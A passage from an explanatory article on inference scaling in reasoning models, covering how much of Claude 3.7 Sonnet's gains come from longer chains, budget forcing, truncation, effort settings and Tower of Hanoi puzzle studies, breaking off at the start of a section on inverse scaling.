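Reward training changes which steps a model takes, but it also makes its chains much longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, lets researchers estimate how much of the gain comes from the extra length. Users could turn its reasoning off or set a token budget for it, so people outside Anthropic could test the same trained model at very different lengths.

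### Dividing the gain

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), used test results from the research group Epoch AI to divide the gain in two. The method works as follows:

1. Plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy at each budget against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The points lie close to a straight line.
2. Mark the presumed base model on the same chart. Ord used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
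3. Measure how far the base model falls below the line. This is the gain from training at equal length.
4. Count the rest of the rise, along the line up to the highest budget, as the gain from longer chains.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
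| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's responses. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the true curve must bend somewhere. This matters most for the practice exams, where the scores come close to one of these limits. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer responses.

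Anson Ho and Arden Berg had compared the same two models a little earlier, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, and estimated that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. They measured each gain by how much more pretraining computation an ordinary model would need to match it. Their central estimate for the total gain was a factor of about ten, which splits evenly into a factor of about 3.2 for the new model with reasoning off and another 3.2 for turning reasoning on.

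The two estimates differ partly because one is in percentage points and the other in multiples of computation. They also treat the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off differently. Even in this mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg credited the whole gain from this step to training, while Ord's method credits the gain from the extra tokens to length.

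Both estimates assume that Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding reasoning training to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic called the version without extended reasoning an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. If the newer model started from a better model, part of the gain at equal length came from that, and Ord's conclusion becomes stronger. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a finished chat model, not a base model. Anthropic may already have trained it to work in steps, in which case the comparison misses some of what training contributes.

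A more basic objection is that training makes the length useful. Letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 30 times as much would not have gained the 28 points. Ord agrees that training taught the model to use such long chains, so the two parts of the gain are not independent causes. The division is more useful for understanding cost. Once Anthropic has paid for the training, the 6 points add nothing to the cost of an answer, but the 28 points take up to 30 times as many tokens for each question.

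### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis costs

A gain of 28 points from 30 times as many tokens is 28 / log₂ 30, or about 5.7 points per doubling. For a model that starts at 1,000 tokens, the first 5.7 points take another 1,000 tokens. The fifth 5.7 points take another 16,000, as the total goes from 16,000 to 32,000. The 6 points that training added at equal length are about the same as the gain from one doubling.

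Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that simple repetition produces similar charts. When researchers ran models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best solution, the share of solved problems also rose in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. A straight line is therefore no evidence that a model uses its tokens better than repeated guessing would, but a steeper line or a higher plateau would be evidence of that. If a method doubles the slope, a gain that took four times as many tokens now takes twice as many.

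Very large token budgets can be extremely expensive. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did very well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, but the high-compute version cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. The Forethought article forecast that costs would fall about fourfold a year, which would close this thousandfold gap in five years.

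Costs have since fallen much faster on at least one measure. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated how quickly it became cheaper to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The median estimate was a 73-fold fall per year. At that rate, costs fall a thousandfold in about 19 months. The estimates vary a lot with the score chosen, and costs on ARC-AGI may fall at a different rate. Still, a later model may need far less computation to reach a result that takes a very long chain of thought today.

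### More tokens for the same task, or for a larger one

Models can also use more tokens because people give them larger tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Greenblatt separates this cause from inference scaling and suggests comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task.

Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and a model does it for $5. If a newer model does a ten-hour task for $50, it uses ten times as many tokens, but the cost is still 5% of the human price of $1,000. If the newer model instead spends $50 on the one-hour task to get it right more often, the cost rises to half the human price. Only the second case is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense. This kind of scaling can't go on for long, because one more doubling would raise the model's cost to $100,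 the same as the person's.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement, since the charts in the post use invented data. This view is compatible with Ord's figures, which hold task size constant by comparing models on fixed sets of problems. But it means that increased spending on tokens doesn't by itself show that models are becoming less economical.

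### Forcing a longer chain

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned to use a large budget. A program can also change the length of a model's reasoning while the model is writing. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this budget forcing in *s1*. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the token that ends it, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the program blocks that token and adds "Wait" instead.

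The researchers applied the method to s1-32B, which they had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning chains from one of Google's Gemini models. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After the program added "Wait", the model recounted and found three.

Forcing the model to continue raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%. That test has 30 problems and the model answered each one once, so the gain is two problems. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500. AIME accuracy levelled off after the program blocked the end token six times. Blocking it too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

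The gains are small, but they contrast with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who lowered a base model's accuracy by inserting "Wait". Unlike that model, s1-32B had learned from long chains of reasoning, and the program added "Wait" only where the model would otherwise have stopped.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed the method much further with three small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, normally used 385 reasoning tokens per problem on GSM8K and answered 82.2% of problems correctly. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% with about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980 tokens, more than 40 times its usual length. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and on two harder mathematics tests.

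Ghosal and colleagues explain both movements by the spread of the answers. After each added "Wait", they sampled several final answers and calculated their entropy. On GSM8K it rose from 0.23 at the normal length to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens, so the model's answers to a given question varied much more. They then show with a simple model why more spread might first help and then hurt. Answers follow a bell curve along a number line, and the reward is another bell curve around the best answer. If *d* is the distance between the two centres and *s* the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

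exp(−d²/2s) / √(2πs)

For d = 3, this gives 0.004 when s = 1, 0.081 when s = 9 and 0.038 when s = 100. A little spread lets some answers reach the reward, but too much scatters them too widely. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion and don't come from better reasoning.

The explanation fits the fall in accuracy better than the rise. In a mathematics test, an answer close to the correct number earns nothing, so random variation seldom turns a wrong answer into a right one. An increase from 82.2% to 87.3% means that the model corrected at least 29% of its wrong answers, which is unlikely by chance. More likely, the first few continuations helped the model correct mistakes, while later ones made it abandon correct answers.

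### Answers that never arrive

At small token budgets, a low score can mean that the model ran out of tokens before it could answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured this by running Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with the same prompts and scoring but different limits on response length.

| Limit in tokens | Responses that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
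| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The model scored much higher with a limit of 512 tokens than with 256 because most of its solutions needed slightly more than 256 tokens, not because it reasoned much better. In a second set of runs, accuracy rose by 40 points between these two limits, although the average response grew only from 235 tokens to 286. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed the average length by three tokens and brought no gain, because the model had usually finished long before reaching 1,024 tokens.

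The problem is worse when a model reasons before it answers. With reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on its reasoning and wrote no final answer. It scored 8.4%, compared with 51.55% with reasoning off, although reasoning normally helps on such problems.

Truncation affects commercial models too. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA's factual questions when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The paper attributes the lower scores at 256 tokens to unfinished reasoning.

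A curve that includes answers cut off by the token limit rises too steeply at the start, so a decomposition like Ord's would overstate how much length contributes. Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no response reaches it, and reporting both the limit and the number of tokens the model used.

### One long chain or many short ones

A budget of 16,000 tokens is enough for one long reasoning chain or about 41 chains of 385 tokens, the normal length for Ghosal and colleagues' smallest model. They tried both on GSM8K. Forcing the model to write one long chain lowered accuracy by 11.8 points from its normal level, while taking a majority vote among separate chains raised it by 10.1 points.

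Muennighoff and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They sampled up to 64 responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and took a vote, but this never did as well as s1-32B writing one long chain of thought.

Neither comparison is quite fair. In the first, the long chain came from a model that was forced to continue past the points where it would have stopped, so the result is weak evidence about chains that a model has learned to write. In the second, the voting model lacked the fine-tuning that s1-32B had received, which may explain most of the gap.

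Whether a few long attempts or many short ones work better should depend on the problem. If a solution takes 8,000 tokens of steps that build on one another, a budget of 16,000 allows two complete attempts, while sixteen attempts of 1,000 tokens would all fail. If a solution takes only 500 tokens but the model often makes mistakes, it works better to spend the budget on many short attempts and take a vote.

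McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used much larger tasks. For each test, they compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total number of tokens. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026.

| Test | Total tokens | One run | Any of ten runs | Ten runs do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
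| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to software) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |

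Splitting the budget across ten runs helped even at small budgets on the two tests where the model only writes an answer. On the other three, where the model uses tools over many steps, ten runs did better only when each run had about a million tokens or more. The ten-run scores are pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of the ten runs solves it, so a user who can't reliably check the answers would get less accurate results.

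The advantage of separate runs was smaller for newer models on all five tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems with one long run than with ten short ones. That test had only twelve problems, so the exact order means little. Still, the trend suggests that newer models make better use of a long run.

### How a model learns an effort setting

Asking for a certain length in the prompt does not reliably produce it. Verma reports that models exceeded tight budgets and fell short of generous ones. Developers can control length better by including the requested length in reward training.

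Ghosal and colleagues mention an early example, L1, by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck. The prompt contains a target number of tokens, and the reward falls as the chain's length departs from it:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α · |target length − actual length|

With α = 0.0003, for instance, a correct response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7 instead of 1.

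The same principle can produce named settings such as "low" and "high". Suppose the prompt specifies low effort, and training subtracts 0.05 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens. The model writes two correct responses and two wrong ones, and in each pair one response is 2,000 tokens long and the other is 6,000. After the penalty, the correct responses earn 0.9 and 0.7, and the wrong ones earn −0.1 and −0.3. The mean is 0.3, so the short correct response has an advantage of +0.6 and the long one has +0.4. (This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) Under "high", with no penalty, both correct responses have an advantage of +0.5.

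Over many problems, the model learns to write short chains when the prompt contains "low". When the prompt contains "high", long chains become more common wherever they succeed more often. The penalty has to be small, or the model will stop working on hard problems to save tokens. OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides explain what their effort settings do but not how the companies trained their models to follow them, so their methods may differ from this one.

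Some settings also combine longer reasoning with parallel work. Raschka describes the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, as similar in effort to Max but faster, because four subagents share the work.

The benefit of a higher effort setting depends on the model as well as the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. OpenAI released both on the same day, but used nine times as much computation to train the larger one. Both usually scored higher with more effort, and the larger model was ahead at every budget. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests the use of tools in customer service.

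More training can also replace some of the length. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with roughly a tenth of the computation needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300). The article gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. These figures come from the best models in each group, which differ in more than training computation, so they give only a rough estimate of how many tokens extra training can replace.

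### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how scores rise with the total number of tokens in a run. They gave the models far larger token budgets than usual, summarized older text when it became too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was right.

The increases in budget varied greatly between tests, so the raw gains are hard to compare. The last column converts them to the gain for ten times as many tokens:

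| Test | Usual budget → tested budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 points |

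The conversion matters for TerminalBench because the budget grew by only a third, which makes the raw gain look negligible. All six models were still improving at the limit, as were all ten models that attempted a separate set of hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, every model had levelled off within the usual budget.

These token counts are much larger than counts of reasoning tokens alone because they include everything the model reads, and it rereads its earlier text and tool results at each step. The scoring is also generous, since a run counts as solved from its first correct submission, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The curves therefore can't fall, so they wouldn't show the decline that Ghosal and colleagues found. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback,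 scores were lower on most tests.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by half-year of release to look for changes over time. Later models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and their scores generally peaked at larger budgets. But returns diminished in every period, and the gain per additional token showed no consistent trend.

### Beyond the lengths used in training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether a model can benefit from more tokens than it ever used in training. If no chain in its reward training exceeded 100,000 tokens, its accuracy might stop rising at about that length, or it might keep rising to a million tokens and more. Tillman calls the second possibility compute extrapolation.

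The definition has to allow for outliers, because one exceptionally long training task would teach the model little. Tillman therefore sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of the training computation goes to tasks that each use no more than N. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond it:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves up to 20 times N has a ceiling of 20.
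- The slope compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain that the curve below N would predict. If a model scores 60% at N, the earlier trend predicts 70% at ten times N and the model reaches 66%, the slope there is 0.6.

According to Tillman, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 probably gained nothing from reasoning at greater length than they had in training. Developers began to overcome this limit only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some subjects. If this is right, a safety test with a modest token budget could miss abilities that appear when a model uses a thousand times more tokens.

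The experiments with forced chains are compatible with the first half of the claim. s1-32B stopped improving after a few continuations, and the small models fine-tuned on R1's chains got worse. But Tillman names none of these models, and forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped may do harm that a naturally longer chain would not.

McFadyen and colleagues' results fit the second half. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. But developers may have trained the later models on longer tasks, in which case N has grown and the models may not be extrapolating at all. The newest model in the study, Claude Mythos Preview, dates from April 2026, so the curves don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

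Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how much computation each task used during training, which generally only a model's developer knows.

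## Tower of Hanoi: accuracy on puzzles of growing size

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move the stack to another peg. Only the top disc on a peg may move, and a larger disc may not go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length while the rules stay the same. This lets researchers vary the number of steps on its own, which is hard to do with competition problems.

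### Four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models from several companies on four puzzles of this kind. The models couldn't use outside tools. A program simulated every move in the final answer and rejected any answer with an illegal move, but it allowed unnecessary legal moves.

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models began to fail |
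|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n discs | 2^n − 1 moves | 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one free square | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
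| Blocks world: restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n | DeepSeek-R1 was right 44% of the time with 4 blocks and almost never with 30 |

The main comparison tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on against the same model with reasoning off, and DeepSeek-R1 against the non-reasoning chat model DeepSeek-V3. Each response could be up to 64,000 tokens long. To equalize computation within each pair, the researchers gave the non-reasoning model more attempts.

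On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds scored close to zero however many tokens they used. On MATH-500, the same pairs of models performed about equally well when given equal computation. The result for medium-sized puzzles is therefore good evidence that one long chain of reasoning can solve problems that many short attempts can't.

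The number of reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then began to fall near the point where accuracy collapsed, although most reasoning chains were far below the token limit. The fall was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how models scale their reasoning.

### How small errors add up

A model that uses the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi can still fail, because it has to get every move right. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, a solution of L moves succeeds with probability p^L. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, so at 99.9% accuracy per move the chance of solving the puzzle is 0.999^1,023, or about 36%.

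| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 4% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to calculate how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate. For a success rate s and an accuracy per step p, the number is ln(s)/ln(p). At a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Making a tenth as many errors therefore allows ten times as many steps, but in the Tower of Hanoi that is only about three more discs. A small, constant error rate would produce a steep drop on a chart with discs on the horizontal axis.

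A model can lower its error rate by correcting mistakes during the chain. If it makes a mistake in 0.1% of moves but catches nine out of ten before continuing, only 0.01% of moves remain wrong. Its chance of solving ten discs rises from 36% to 90%, though its chance of solving fifteen is still only 4%. To get this benefit, the model has to check moves as it writes them, or write the list once in its chain and copy a corrected version into the answer.

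Models often don't correct their mistakes. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B without reasoning tried to solve the seven-disc puzzle and at move 23 put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. It wrote 40 more moves and then wrote that the puzzle was solved, after only 63 of the 127 moves required.

### Testing the objections

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the failures on the design of the experiments. One objection is that the full list of moves may not fit within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 discs take about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but 13 discs take about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this objection for the largest puzzles and removed those with more than 12 discs from the revised paper. But models were already failing at eight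 discs, which take only about 2,600 tokens.

Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would explain a list that ends too soon, but not an illegal move in the middle of one. With ten discs, the first illegal move typically came within about the first 100 moves. The remark is more useful for explaining the fall in reasoning tokens, because a model that has learned to avoid very long answers may also plan less for them. The fall would then come from a habit acquired in training, which further training could change. The puzzle results don't show which explanation is right.

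Another objection is that some of the river crossings were impossible. With a boat for three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original paper counted every response to these puzzles as a failure. The revised version leaves them out. The main result for this puzzle still holds, because models already failed with three pairs, often at the fourth of 11 moves.

This failure is also hard to attribute to accumulated errors. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete 11 moves 90% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, with almost perfect accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen few river crossings of this size in training. Whatever the reason, the models seem to have had trouble finding a valid plan or checking it against the rules.

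Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Accuracy was very high, although there were too few trials for a precise figure, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The models evidently knew the method, though they may have simply recalled it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. They also didn't have to write out the 32,767 moves, because a computer running the program would do that.

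Shojaee and colleagues' own results support this explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy didn't improve when they put the solution method in the prompt, which is what one would expect if the models already knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out. They found the same with checker jumping, but the method they supplied there was a trial-and-error search that didn't specify the next move, so this result is weaker evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

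They also tested whether random sampling caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 never solved the eight-disc puzzle with greedy decoding, but solved it 18% of the time with sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not accumulated errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

The objections therefore don't disprove the collapse in accuracy or the fall in tokens. The Tower of Hanoi results are weak evidence that models can't reason about larger puzzles, because listing many moves without a mistake is hard even with the right method. The river crossing results are better evidence of a problem with reasoning, but they come from only one kind of puzzle.

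### When the error rate rises

The simple calculation assumes a constant error rate, but the rate varied in Shojaee and colleagues' experiments. A first error around move 100 suggests about 99% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle only 73% of the time, but the actual success rate was close to 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten, although the same method solves both puzzles.

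Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different curve. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a rule for choosing the disc at each move and asked for the first c moves with ten discs. They shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. In their theory, the network pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, these small deviations build up, and the output becomes wrong once their sum crosses a threshold. In one simple case, the formula for accuracy is

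1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

where r measures the noise. With r = 1/40,000, accuracy is 98% at 100 moves, 63% at 200 and 22% at 400. A constant error rate that also gives 63% at 200 moves would give 80% at 100 and 40% at 400. The new curve stays high for longer and then falls faster.

The full formula fitted the results for the Tower of Hanoi and most of seven other tasks well, while the constant-rate formula fitted poorly. However, the full formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, so a good fit is only modest evidence for the proposed cause. The full formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but worked once the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

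### Misled by earlier mistakes

Past errors can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists words with a number for each. In each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Almost all of the first models they tested got the first turn right nearly every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was giving the correct total less than half the time within 15 turns.

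The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, they checked whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Updates became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models without reasoning, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as errors increased. Conversation length alone can't explain the decline, since it was the same with and without errors.

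With reasoning on, Qwen3 models stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward training may have taught them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The models also no longer saw the reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, which suggests at least part of the benefit comes from starting fresh.

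The experiment shows that reasoning protected these models from mistakes in earlier turns, but it doesn't show that reasoning protects them from mistakes earlier in the same chain, which remain in the model's input. Shojaee and colleagues found that when models failed large puzzles, they often settled on a wrong solution early and spent the rest of the chain on it.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the models they tested could do more than six. The last column of the table below converts the results for reasoning models into accuracy per step, assuming a constant error rate.

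| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could do 18 times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. These figures don't apply directly to puzzles, because a model can add numbers in any order, while each move in a puzzle depends on the one before it.

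### Newer models on the same puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping and river crossing. Accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They treat the abrupt drop as a sign that models rely on rules of thumb, since accuracy should decline gradually with real step-by-step reasoning. But their paper also uses the formula p^L, the chance of getting all L steps right when each has probability p of being right. This formula produces a steep drop even when a model follows the right method throughout.

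The puzzle size at which models fail has increased, at least when a program divides up the work. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the solution strategy in the prompt and had the model make each move in a separate call, seeing only the current position. With up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini made an error in at most 8% of attempts at any step. Voting can correct such errors. If the program repeats a step until one answer leads by three votes, a wrong answer that the model gives 8% of the time wins about once in 1,500 steps.

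Checker jumping was harder because the errors were concentrated on a few positions. At some steps, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made the same mistake more than half the time, and voting only reinforces such mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model write eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined the predictions from neighbouring positions. These are the success rates for GPT-5.2 at low effort:

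| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Separate steps | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting worked with 16 checkers but not with 15, so the number of moves alone doesn't determine whether a model fails. A single position where it is consistently wrong can make it fail. Looking ahead presumably helps because a bad move soon leads to a position that contradicts the strategy. The 2025 models began to fail with four checkers of each colour, but they had to find the strategy themselves and write everything in one response, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

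The fall in reasoning tokens doesn't appear in every test. *Are More Tokens Rational?* by Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) describes a task in which a model must find the two variables that determine an outcome. As the number of candidate variables rose from 3 to 16, the number of possible pairs rose from 3 to 120. DeepSeek-R1 remained almost perfectly accurate, and its text grew only linearly, partly because it switched from testing pairs one by one to ruling them out. The model could solve these problems, so the result is compatible with token use dropping only once a model starts to fail.

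*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested newer models on logical deductions. The problems grew from 3 rules at depth 2 to 95 at depth 10. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used somewhat more tokens on deeper problems, but always fewer than 20,000. The paper describes this as efficient, but accuracy declined with depth, so the models may just as well have reasoned too little. Qwen3.5 used more and more tokens as depth increased, apparently without much benefit.

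### Larger problems and larger models

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how accuracy and length depend on both the size of the problem and the size of the model. They used five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and four tasks:

- adding n whole numbers from 0 to 100
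- deciding whether n brackets are properly nested
- deciding whether a string of n zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones
- finding the entry at a given position in a list of n numbers.

The problem size n ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each size. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with n, towards a floor that in some cases reflected guessing. Ignoring the floor, accuracy is proportional to exp(−n/ν), where ν is the decay scale, so it drops to 37% of its starting value when n equals ν.

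For addition, the decay scale ν was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. If accuracy started at 100% and decayed toward zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest 76%. The largest model has 47 times as many parameters, but its decay scale is only 14 times as long. Across the five models, ν grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69, so doubling a model's size lets it handle problems about 1.6 times as large. The other tasks also showed diminishing returns to model size.

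The number of tokens in correct responses grew as a power of n. For finding an entry in a list, the exponent was between 0.52 and 0.57, so a list twice as long took about 1.45 times as many tokens. Larger models used about as many tokens as smaller ones on most tasks. Laber and colleagues offer two possible reasons: a method needs the same number of operations whichever model carries it out, and training rewards correct answers but not short ones.

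Averaging only correct responses may understate how fast length grows, if the longest attempts fail most often. The exponential curve was an assumption, though it fitted the data well. Tests at intervals of 50 could easily miss the high plateau in Raju and Netrapalli's formula. The five models come from one family from January 2025, and they differ in more than size, because the largest is built on Llama and the others on Qwen.

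Larger models don't write shorter solutions, but they can score higher by being right more often at the same length. They can then solve more problems within a given token budget, which would make this finding consistent with Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that models with more training computation need far fewer tokens to reach a given score.

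## Tasks where longer reasoning brings nothing or lowers accuracy

Models fail large puzzles partly because they have to get many steps right in a row. But longer reasoning can also lower accuracy on questions that hardly need any steps. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe several such tasks. They had to design them specially, because accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests such as GSM8K stayed high with longer reasoning. (Ghosal and colleagues did lower accuracy on GSM8K, but by forcing small models far past their usual length.)

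### An apple and an orange

In the simplest task, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, then asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2, but the researchers inserted one to five distractors between the statement and the question. These were either irrelevant sentences with numbers in them or pieces of Python code.

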